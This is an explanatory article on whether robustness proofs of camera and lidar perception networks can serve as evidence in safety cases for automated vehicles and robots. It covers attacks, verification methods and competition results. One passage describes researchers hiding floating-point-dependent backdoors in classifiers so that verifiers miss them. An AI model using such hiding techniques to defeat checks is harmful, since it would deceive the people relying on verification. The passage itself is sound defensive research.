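# Norm-bounded robustness of perception networks as evidence in safety cases for automated driving and robotics

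## What are a safety case and a norm-bounded robustness measurement?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers write one to guide their own work and to convince a regulator. Norm-bounded robustness is a much narrower property than safety. A neural network has it if its output stays the same (or stays correct) as long as the change to its input stays within a fixed mathematical limit.

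Perception networks turn data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into labels, boxes, distances or maps for an automated car or a robot. A developer who has proved a property of such a network would like to use the proof as evidence in the safety case.

### A small safety case

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the modern safety case to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to include an argument explaining how the design, checks and tests combine to make the system safe. In the 1990s, these arguments became structured. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system and its surroundings. Evidence is a record of an observation or analysis, such as a test result or a proof. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

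Engineers usually draw all this as a tree, with one broad claim at the top and evidence at the leaves. For a driverless shuttle, part of the tree might look like this:

- The vehicle does not hit pedestrians in its operational design domain.
  - The pedestrian detector reports every pedestrian near the vehicle's path, early enough, and within 50 cm of the true position.
    - Evidence: the detector's results on labelled test images, and on a test track with dummies.
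  - The planning software brakes or steers for every pedestrian that the detector reports.
  - The brakes stop the vehicle within the distance that the planning software assumes.
  - There is no other way for the vehicle to hit a pedestrian.

The 50 cm comes from a published example. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that starts from the rule that the car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and derives from it the accuracy that the detector needs. No developer could defend "does not hit" as an absolute, so in a real case the top claim would put a limit on a probability. Salay and colleagues' top claim is that the chance of a misperception leading to a crash stays below a set value.

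Without the last line of the tree, all the other sub-claims could be true and the shuttle could still reverse over somebody standing where no camera points. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step between claims to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the parent claim must be true. Anything else that must be true for a step to be deductive goes into the tree as another claim, with its own evidence.

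At the leaves, that kind of strictness runs out. Suppose the detector found 9,900 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the test images. That is a fact about those images. That it will find pedestrians in the street is an inference, and somebody has to judge how good the inference is. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure that they give, which they credit to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the two:

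(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

If a good detector passes a test 95 times in 100 and a dangerous one passes it 90 times in 100, the measure is 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, so a pass is almost no evidence that the detector is good. If the dangerous detector passes only 10 times in 100, the measure is 0.85/1.05, or about 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting real numbers into the formula. They want assessors to ask, at least roughly, whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false.

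A defeater is a specific reason to doubt that a piece of evidence supports its claim. For example, the test images may all show dry summer days, or the engineers may have retrained the network after the test. Bloomfield and Rushby call these defeaters undercutting, because the evidence is insufficient or does not quite connect to the claim. They call a defeater rebutting if it is evidence against the claim itself, such as a recording of the detector missing a child on a scooter.

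Papers use different terms for doubts about a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses "undermining" for doubts about whether the evidence is reliable and "undercutting" for flaws in the inference. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) apply "defeater" to anything that weakens a safety claim. Their example is a small drone that can fly safely in the current wind unless it meets unexpected wind shear higher up. Doubts about a robustness result are mostly about the inference, because the safety claim may not follow from the proof even when the proof is flawless.

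(Safety cases are also becoming a regulatory requirement. The draft of the global UN rules on automated driving, as summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, obliges manufacturers to submit one.)

### Operating limits, faults and insufficiencies

The top claim in the tree holds only "in its operational design domain" (ODD), meaning the conditions for which the makers designed the system, such as roads, places, weather, light and traffic. Under the definition in the international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the conditions can be spatial, temporal or environmental, or can concern the vehicle itself, such as its speed. The shuttle's domain might be the streets of one district, at up to 40 km/h, by day and night, in rain but not in snow.

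The developer then has to show that the shuttle will stop safely when snow begins to fall, but not that the detector works in snow. The two claims need different evidence. The claim about the detector covers every condition inside the domain, including a wet street at dusk, even if no test image shows one.

When a vehicle misses a pedestrian inside its domain, the cause can be a fault, meaning a breakage or error such as a loose camera cable, a corrupted memory cell or a programming mistake. The older ISO 26262 series of standards covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Its premise is that the intended function is safe and that danger comes from departures from it.

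That assumption fails for systems that have to interpret their surroundings. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a highway. Every component works as built, but the design isn't good enough for the situation. ISO calls this a functional insufficiency, and the feature of the scene that caused the mistake is the triggering condition. The specification can also be insufficient, as when a vehicle meets an uncommon road sign that the requirements omit.

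The boundary between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is partly a matter of convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but treats them separately because they call for different countermeasures. The distinction is useful for neural networks because a network that misses a pedestrian against a low sun is computing exactly what its training led it to compute, and there may be no bug to find. Poor robustness is also a functional insufficiency. ISO lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input or to diverse environmental conditions among the ways a fault-free system can become dangerous, and adds that such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. This wording is broad and does not specify how to measure robustness.

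### What perception networks output

Salay and colleagues describe a perception task as a function from inputs to correct outputs, and a network as another function that approximates it. A misperception is a frame (one input with its output) on which the two functions disagree. In a car, an object detector takes a camera image and outputs bounding boxes, which are rectangles around vehicles and people, usually with a label for each. A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, pavement or vehicle. Lidar networks typically output three-dimensional boxes, from which the planning software can read distances.

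Robots need other outputs. A map of free floor and obstacles is often more useful to a mobile robot in a warehouse than a list of named objects. The network on an industrial arm may output the position and orientation of the next part to pick up, or whether a person has entered the work area. Many underwater vehicles rely on sonar because light does not carry far in water, and their networks may output the type of seabed, the outline of a pipeline or the bearing of an obstacle.

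For robustness, "the output stays the same" has an obvious meaning when the output is a single label, but a much less obvious one when it is a distance in metres or a set of boxes that can gain or lose a member. Outputs also differ in how much they matter, which a plain count of changed outputs ignores. Salay and colleagues point out that failing to detect a nearby vehicle may be hazardous, while the same failure far away may be harmless.

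### Distance between two images

To say that a change is small, one needs a way to put a single number on its size, and a norm does that. Take a greyscale image with only three pixels, whose brightness can run from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

x = (50, 128, 230)

Now change it slightly, to x′ = (53, 128, 226). The perturbation, which is the difference between the two, is (3, 0, −4).

- The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel. Here it is 4.
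- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5.
- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that changed, which is 2. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double it, but the name has stuck.)

The choice of norm decides which changes count as small. Here are some other things that could happen to the same three pixels:

| Change to (50, 128, 230) | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
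|---|---|---|---|
| The small change above | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Every pixel gets brighter by 10 | 10 | 17.3 | 3 |
| The middle pixel goes black | 128 | 128 | 1 |
| The image slides one pixel to the right, giving (50, 50, 128) | 102 | 128.4 | 2 |

The black pixel is the largest change of the four in L∞ and the smallest in L0. The slide is slightly larger than the black pixel in L2, even though a person would hardly notice a one-pixel shift in a full-sized photograph. This is because the norms measure how much the value at each pixel position changes, regardless of what the picture shows.

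A norm ball is the set of all inputs whose distance from a given input is at most a fixed radius, usually written ε (epsilon). In the L∞ norm with ε = 4, the ball around x contains every image whose first pixel is between 46 and 54, second between 124 and 132, and third between 226 and 234. Each pixel can take nine whole-number values, so the ball contains 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 images. The altered image (53, 128, 226) is one of them, but it is outside the L2 ball of the same radius because its L2 distance from x is 5.

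A one-megapixel colour photograph has three million values, and the number of images in its L∞ ball of radius 4 has about 2.9 million digits. Nobody can test them all, so researchers either use an attack to search the ball for a failure or prove mathematically that it contains none.

### Staying the same and being right

A network f is locally robust at an input x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

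The double bars stand for the size of the change in the chosen norm. The condition means that every input in the ball around x gives the same output as x. When the output is a number, such as a distance, exact equality is too strict, so the condition is instead that f(x′) stays within some tolerance of f(x).

The definition applies to a single input x, so researchers measure robustness by checking the condition at each input in a test set and reporting the share that pass. How well this share represents robustness in use depends on how closely the test set matches the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the vehicle will meet.

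The formula does not refer to the true label. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, illustrate this with a classifier that outputs "dog" for every image, which makes it robust at every input and at any radius, but useless. They conclude that robustness can support a claim about reliability only when the unchanged output is also correct, a property they call astuteness.

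In practice, one checks that the network is right at x and robust around x, and infers that it is right throughout the ball. This inference fails if the correct answer changes somewhere inside the ball. Zhao and colleagues address this by citing an earlier finding that, in real image datasets, images from different classes lay at least 2r apart, where r was three to seven times the radius that robustness studies commonly use. The usual balls are therefore too small to stretch from one class to another on those datasets. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that the same is true of classification problems in general.

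The same point applies to numerical outputs, such as the position estimate covered by the shuttle's 50 cm requirement. Suppose the detector places a pedestrian 30 cm from the true position in one image, and a proof shows that the estimate moves by at most 15 cm within the ball. If the pedestrian's true position is the same in every image in the ball, the error is at most 45 cm, and the detector meets the requirement on all of them. Now suppose the detector is 60 cm off and its estimate is the same for every image in the ball. It is then perfectly robust within the ball but violates the requirement on every image in it.

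### A measure from outside safety engineering

Norm-bounded robustness came out of research on adversarial examples. In the early 2010s, machine-learning researchers found that they could change an image classifier's output by altering the image too faintly for a person to see. Zhao and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input inside the norm ball that the network classifies differently from the input at the centre. A norm was a convenient stand-in for "too small to matter" because it is exact, quick to compute, and applicable to any set of images.

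The figure of 50 cm comes from reasoning about what the car must do when a pedestrian is on a crossing. A safety engineer would have chosen ε in a similar way, but the usual values do not come from a list of hazards or from measurements of what rain does to a camera image.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) studied gaps in the assurance of autonomous road vehicles in the *TIGARS* project. They wrote that pointwise robustness, their term for robustness around individual inputs, fails to provide evidence for the robustness of the system. That may be too strong. Few people would want the shuttle to use a detector that loses a pedestrian because a few pixels changed by 4 brightness levels out of 255, and a proof that this cannot happen on a given image does rule something out. But the shuttle's top claim is about people in the street, in rain and at dusk, seen through a camera that ages.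 It remains unclear how much a proof about small changes to stored images should add to confidence in that claim, and what other evidence has to supply the rest.

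## How is robustness to norm-bounded perturbations measured or proved?

To check a network's robustness, researchers can search the norm ball around an input for a failure, or calculate bounds on the network's outputs across the ball. With randomised smoothing, they classify many noisy copies of the input, take the most common label, and derive a guarantee from its count.

A network small enough to check by hand makes the methods easier to compare. Its input is two pixels, x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 12 on the scale from 0 to 255, and it chooses between two labels. Its hidden layer has two neurons with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

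h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 16)

The output is s = h₂ − h₁ + 1, the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one, so the network classifies the input correctly when s is positive. For the original pixels, h₁ = 4, h₂ = 12 and s = 9. The network is locally robust at radius 4 in the L∞ norm if s stays positive for every x₁ from 12 to 20 and every x₂ from 8 to 16.

### Searching for a failure

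The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image, or at a random point in the ball, and repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient, which is how fast s changes as each pixel gets brighter.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers s.
3. If a pixel has left the ball, move it back to the edge.

Near the original pixels, s equals 2x₂ − 15, so only the second pixel affects s. PGD darkens that pixel to 8, the edge of the ball, where s = 1. If s had become negative, the resulting image would have disproved robustness, and anyone could have confirmed this by running the network on it. Because s stayed positive, the attack establishes only that the lowest value of s in the ball is 1 or less.

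Over a whole test set, empirical robust accuracy, the share of images the network still classifies correctly under attack, is likewise an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. PGD can miss failures because it follows the local slope, which may be flat or may lead to a part of the ball that contains no failures, so researchers restart it from many random points. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein's AutoAttack (2020) runs four attacks in a fixed configuration: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and one that tries random changes and needs no gradient.

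Results from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verification tools, show how badly a failed search for counterexamples can mislead. One 2025 entrant, SobolBox, samples the input region, improves the most extreme samples with an optimiser, and answers "proved" if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that SobolBox gave this answer for 795 of 1,080 tasks about a sentence classifier. The winning tool settled all 1,080 tasks and found counterexamples in 647, so the property held in only 433. At least 362 of SobolBox's 795 answers were therefore wrong, even though each input had only 30 numbers, compared with millions in a camera image.

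In verification, a method is sound if every case it declares robust is robust, and complete if it recognises every robust case. As Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a test that answers "robust" whenever an attack finds no adversarial example is complete but not sound. Soundness matters more than completeness for a safety case, because a wrong "robust" answer would be used as evidence.

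### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) writes the step in terms of the middle and the half-width of each interval. If a layer has weights W and biases b, and its inputs have centres c and radii r, then its outputs before the ReLU have

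centre = W·c + b, radius = |W|·r,

where |W| means that every weight loses its minus sign. For the small network, c = (16, 12) and r = (4, 4):

- x₁ − x₂ has centre 4 and radius 8, so it lies between −4 and 12.
- x₁ + x₂ − 16 has centre 12 and radius 8, so it lies between 4 and 20.
- After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 0 and 12, and h₂ between 4 and 20.
- The lowest possible s is 4 − 12 + 1 = −7, and the highest is 20 − 0 + 1 = 21.

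A proof needs the lower limit to be positive, so IBP cannot prove robustness here, though the network may still be robust. The limit combines h₁ = 12, which requires the first pixel to be 20, with h₂ = 4, which requires the same pixel to be 12. These cannot both happen at once, but IBP doesn't account for this because it bounds each neuron separately.

With more than two labels, the procedure checks that the lower limit of the correct label's score is above the upper limit of every other score. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), this takes only two passes through the network. However, the intervals get looser from layer to layer, and on a deep network with ordinary training they soon become too wide to prove anything. Developers can address this with certified training, in which the training loss includes the worst case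 that the intervals allow. In the 2019 paper, training starts with the ordinary loss, and the weight of the worst-case loss gradually rises to one half.

### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Linear relaxation keeps the connection between neurons by bounding each one with straight lines instead of two constants. Write z₁ for x₁ − x₂, which lies between −4 and 12. Over that range, the graph of max(0, z₁) is flat up to zero and then rises. It never goes above the straight line that joins its two ends, so

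h₁ ≤ 0.75 z₁ + 3.

The other neuron needs no approximation, because its input is always positive and h₂ is simply x₁ + x₂ − 16. Substituting both into s gives

s ≥ (x₁ + x₂ − 16) − 0.75 (x₁ − x₂) − 3 + 1 = 0.25 x₁ + 1.75 x₂ − 18.

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 12 and x₂ = 8, where it is −1. This is much better than −7, but still not a proof.

Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the problem in two at the neuron that caused the loss. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂, and s = 2x₂ − 15, which is at least 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is zero, and s = x₁ + x₂ − 15, which is at least 5. The lower limit is positive in both cases, so the network is robust. The overall lower limit of 1 is exact, because PGD has already found a point where s = 1.

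A real network may have thousands of neurons whose input can take either sign, and every split can double the number of cases. The exact problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network, but the tools settle many branches long before they have split every neuron. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, works this way on graphics processors. For neurons that also need a lower line, it adjusts the slope by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. It also includes the conditions of each branch (such as "x₁ is at least x₂") when it computes the bounds.

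### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns the original classifier f into a new one, g, without examining the network's internals. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines g(x) as the label that f gives most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each value of x.

Suppose f gives the top label on a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker who moves x by an L2 distance R also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by R. However the labels are arranged in the space of images, this cannot reduce the top label's share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (The worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move.) The top label keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, and that gives the radius

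R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

*Position* (2025), a paper on whether certified robustness implies security, gives a more general formula that also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's share of the votes. This formula reduces to the one above if the runner-up gets all the remaining votes.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so practitioners estimate it by sampling. A typical procedure runs f on 100,000 noisy copies of the input, counts how many receive the top label, and calculates a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. The formula then uses this bound in place of p. If the bound is below one half, the procedure returns no certificate.

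If σ = 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and p = 0.99, which takes about 99,100 votes out of 100,000, then the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker who spreads that L2 distance evenly across a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels can change each value by less than one brightness level out of 255.

Sampling also limits how large the radius can get. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower confidence bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is 3.81, so no image can get a radius above about 3.8σ, which is 1.9 here. A hundred times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.8σ. A larger σ would raise it more, but the network would then misclassify more images because of the heavier noise.

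The certificate differs from a deterministic proof in two ways that matter for a safety case. First, it has an error probability. At an error level of 0.001 per image, we should expect up to ten false certificates in 10,000. Second, it applies to g, not f, so it doesn't cover the shuttle's output if the shuttle runs the plain network f on each camera frame. To run g, the shuttle has to take the vote on every frame. With 1,000 noisy copies per frame and 30 frames per second, that requires 30,000 network runs per second, and a vote of only 1,000 can still be wrong if two labels are close.

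### Distances, boxes, pixel labels and lidar points

When the output is a number, the bounds work as before but the final check uses a tolerance. If a pedestrian is 20 m away and the safety requirement allows an error of 50 cm, the proof must show that the estimate stays between 19.5 m and 20.5 m for every image in the ball. In a similar VNN-COMP benchmark, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a given distance and a second estimates the distance from the picture. The tools must prove or disprove that the estimate stays within a set range as the distance and four settings of the image generator vary, not the pixels. Three tools settled all 21 tasks in 2025, with 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

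Smoothing also works for numerical outputs, using the median of the noisy outputs instead of a vote. If the input moves by an L2 distance of σ, the standard deviation of the noise, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy outputs at the original input. A developer can then check whether that range is within the tolerance.

In object detection, the usual measure of how well a predicted box matches the true one is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a proof shows that the predicted box has the same size and is shifted sideways by at most 10 pixels, then the boxes share at least 30 × 100 pixels and cover at most 50 × 100. The IoU is therefore at least 0.6.

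In general all four edges of the box can move, and IoU is an awkward function of them. *VerifIoU* (2024) extends interval bound propagation to IoU for a network that finds a runway in an aircraft's camera image. It covers a single box and leaves for future work both the popular YOLO family of detectors and non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes boxes overlapping a more confident one. Leaving out non-maximum suppression is a big omission for street scenes, where two pedestrians may stand close together and a slightly higher score for one box can cause the other to be deleted. *VerifIoU* also doesn't settle the distance from the runway at which the box should be stable or the IoU threshold it should meet, both of which have to come from the safety requirements.

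The competition's own YOLO benchmark checks a weaker property. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a modified YOLOv2 detector that takes 52 × 52 pixel images and has a much smaller backbone than the original. The property holds if at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. Proving this would rule out losing the pedestrian, but not a false detection that makes the shuttle brake unnecessarily.

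For segmentation, the result is usually the share of pixels whose label provably stays the same. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* applies this approach to maps of which pixels influenced a classifier's decision, treating each map as a segmentation. With smoothing, the error probabilities add up over the pixels. An error level of 0.001 for each of a million pixels allows about 1,000 false certificates in one image. To keep the chance of even one false certificate below 0.001, each pixel needs an error level of one in a billion, which lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to about 3.5σ (for 100,000 samples). The share of certified pixels also counts every pixel equally, although a pedestrian may cover only a few hundred.

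A lidar scan is a list of points in space, so the developer must first define a small change. The developer can let every point move by up to a few centimetres, or let an attacker add or delete a certain number of points, which is closer to the L0 norm. Many lidar networks first sort the points into a grid of cells. A point that moves a millimetre across a cell boundary changes the grid abruptly, so simple interval bounds have to cover both cells. For systems that combine a camera with lidar, *COMMIT* (2024) calculates a lower limit on the IoU of three-dimensional boxes by dividing the smallest possible shared volume by the largest possible combined volume.

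### What the tools can prove in 2026

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 tasks on 553 networks. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and each task has a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, a 2014 classifier for ImageNet photographs with 150,528 input values. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 benchmark has only 18 tasks, and in some of them only one pixel may change. Another network has up to 68 million parameters, but only five of its inputs vary. Many current perception systems use transformers, but the two vision transformers in the benchmark that tests them on pixel changes have at most 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers made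 them shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify.

Easier verification problems have become routine. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its 186 tasks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes per task.

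For image classifiers, the most informative numbers come from networks that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, produced with certified training. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 pixels and 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues give these results:

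| Dataset and L∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

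Ordinary training reaches well over 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a developer who wants proofs at a radius of 8/255 has to accept a network that misclassifies more than 40% of images even without an attack. That error rate would be too high for pedestrian detection in any safety case.

The timeouts also make the certified accuracies harder to compare. At a radius of 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all its unfinished images were robust, it would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower one, so we don't know which is more robust. The 2,994 timeouts in the table took about 35 days of computing.

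Driving data appear in the competition only on a small scale. One benchmark uses images of German traffic signs, at 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels, and networks with up to 1.8 million parameters whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1. It tests three images per network, which is too few to estimate certified accuracy, at five radii from 1 to 15, with 480 seconds for each task. Only one benchmark, from the aerospace company Collins, comes close to the resolution of a real camera. It has 1.2 million input values and consists of six tasks with a total time limit of six hours.

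Smoothing scales better to large images because it only requires running the network. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet test images at an L2 radius of 0.5, using a separate network to remove the noise before classification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaced most of the sampling with a formula and reported certification nearly ten times as fast. Its accuracies are surprisingly high. On CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3 (L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes), it reported 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The formula passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. Unless the certificate also accounts for the approximation error, the radius is an estimate rather than a guarantee, so a developer should check this before using the numbers as evidence.

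The word "verified" in the competition results also needs careful reading. On 200 CIFAR-100 tasks in 2025, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples and left 71 tasks undecided. Since 190 and 29 add up to 219, at least 19 tasks had both a reported proof and a reported counterexample. The organisers scored the competition twice, with slightly different rules for accepting counterexamples. They counted no wrong answers for NNV under the stricter rule and 19 over the whole regular track under the more tolerant one. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

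Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Some of the competition's benchmarks exist only to catch these bugs, and contain either counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find or logic puzzles with known answers. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Anthropic's AI coding tool Claude Code. A good score is some evidence that a verifier works, but a safety case that relies on a proof would still need a separate claim that the verifier is correct, with its own evidence.

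### From the verified network to the deployed one

Almost all of these methods prove properties of a function computed with real numbers. The computer in the vehicle uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. If the computer subtracts first and then adds, the result is 1. Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order is fastest, which can change with the hardware, software library and batch size.

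Szász and colleagues show that a verifier can bound the real-number result correctly and still miss results that the deployed network produces. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits and added neurons that calculate sums like the one above. The value of the sum depends on the computing environment, and the difference switches on a backdoor that changes the network's answers. One of their networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

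They then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, on five such networks. Every configuration missed the backdoor that depends on precision. Of the three backdoors that depend on the order of addition, every configuration caught the easiest to detect and missed the best hidden, although none of the eight environments in the experiments triggered the best-hidden one.

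These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment gives no failure rate for networks without a backdoor. The result matters most to a developer who buys a network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to detect tampering. In a network without a backdoor, rounding usually changes the scores too little to invalidate a proof with a wide margin (such as the limit of 1 in the two-pixel network).

Floating-point error can overturn a robustness proof that holds by a narrow margin. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to an existing trained network that contradict a verifier's robustness claims. In the 2025 verification competition, the organisers saw for the first time counterexamples that violate the property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they fixed one version of the software that checks counterexamples,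 and stopped penalising a tool if its counterexample misses by no more than 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the borderline cases reproducible but does not show what would happen on other hardware.

Some tools account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, claim that it is floating-point sound when it runs on an ordinary processor, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for proofs that limit how fast the output can change. Szász and colleagues argue that a practically sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the deployment environment. Interval bounds are sound for the deployed network if the vehicle always performs the operations in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. A developer can arrange this with some loss of speed.

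Quantisation changes the network more than rounding does. To save memory and energy, developers often convert the weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers before they install the network in a vehicle. The result is a different function, so a proof about the original network does not apply to it unless somebody also bounds the difference. It's better to verify the quantised network itself. Integer sums don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising way to achieve practically sound verification, because its rounding errors have known limits.

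Preprocessing can prevent a robustness result from applying to the vehicle, even if the arithmetic is exact. Before a camera image reaches the network, other software corrects its colours, may compress it, and shrinks it to the right size. The norm ball is usually centred on this preprocessed image. If the test images were resized by one method and the vehicle uses another, pixels along sharp edges can differ by far more than 4 brightness levels, so the vehicle's version of a test image may lie outside the ball before any perturbation. The radius can also be wrong. Many networks divide the pixel values by a constant of about 0.22 before the first layer, and a developer who enters ε = 4/255 after this step instead of before it has proved robustness to a change of less than one brightness level.

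## Which claims in a safety case can a robustness result support?

A robustness proof establishes that a network gives the same output throughout one norm ball. Researchers disagree about whether this supports any claim that matters for safety. Heidy Khlaaf and Philippa Ryan, who wrote the chapter on formal verification in the TIGARS report by Bloomfield and colleagues, could not see one. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend robustness as a minimal requirement for safe use where security is critical. (ℓp is the collective name for the family of norms that includes L2 and L∞.)

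A proof of norm-bounded robustness is excellent evidence for some narrow claims about stored images, but very weak evidence for a claim about pedestrians in the street.

### Khlaaf and Ryan's objections

A robustness proof covers a region around an image, usually a norm ball, and Khlaaf and Ryan consider this choice of region arbitrary. A larger ball doesn't help, because it takes in images that look plainly different while still leaving out others that look the same. The proof also applies only around the images in the test set, and the shuttle will meet other images that nobody can list in advance. Finally, Khlaaf and Ryan say that robustness researchers assume an odd attacker, who has to alter a given image too faintly for a person to notice, when somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply cover the sign.

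They also objected that the tools were too slow and too specialised. That objection is dated, since the networks they discussed had at most hundreds of neurons. Their other objections don't depend on how fast the tools are.

On its own, the point about future images would also rule out the detector's 9,900 correct results on 10,000 test images as evidence, because no test of a camera network can list all future inputs. Developers normally respond by treating the test images as a sample. A proof does not remove the need for sampling, although the word "proof" may suggest otherwise.

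Khlaaf and Ryan think formal verification could work for some planning software. They discuss ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which engineers already had a large table of correct advice before anyone trained a network to reproduce it. With that table, engineers could specify what the network should do. No such table exists for pedestrians, and Khlaaf and Ryan suspect that vision networks may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

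This is the hardest of their points to answer. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "pedestrian" that a verifier could use. Local robustness avoids the need for one by comparing the network's output on one image with its output on nearby images. This makes local robustness provable, but it is far removed from the safety claim because the comparison doesn't check whether any of those outputs is correct.

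### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

Khlaaf and Ryan's argument about attackers draws on *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which classifies attackers by what they can change. The most restricted attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may make only undetectable changes. Other attackers only have to preserve the content. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video to evade a copyright filter, because viewers only want to see the fight. Others, such as someone trying to unlock a stolen phone, can show the system any face or mask.

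Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. A subtle change can help an attacker avoid discovery for longer, but an attacker who fails with one can try an obvious change. They point out that knocking over a stop sign works in any light, against any network, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

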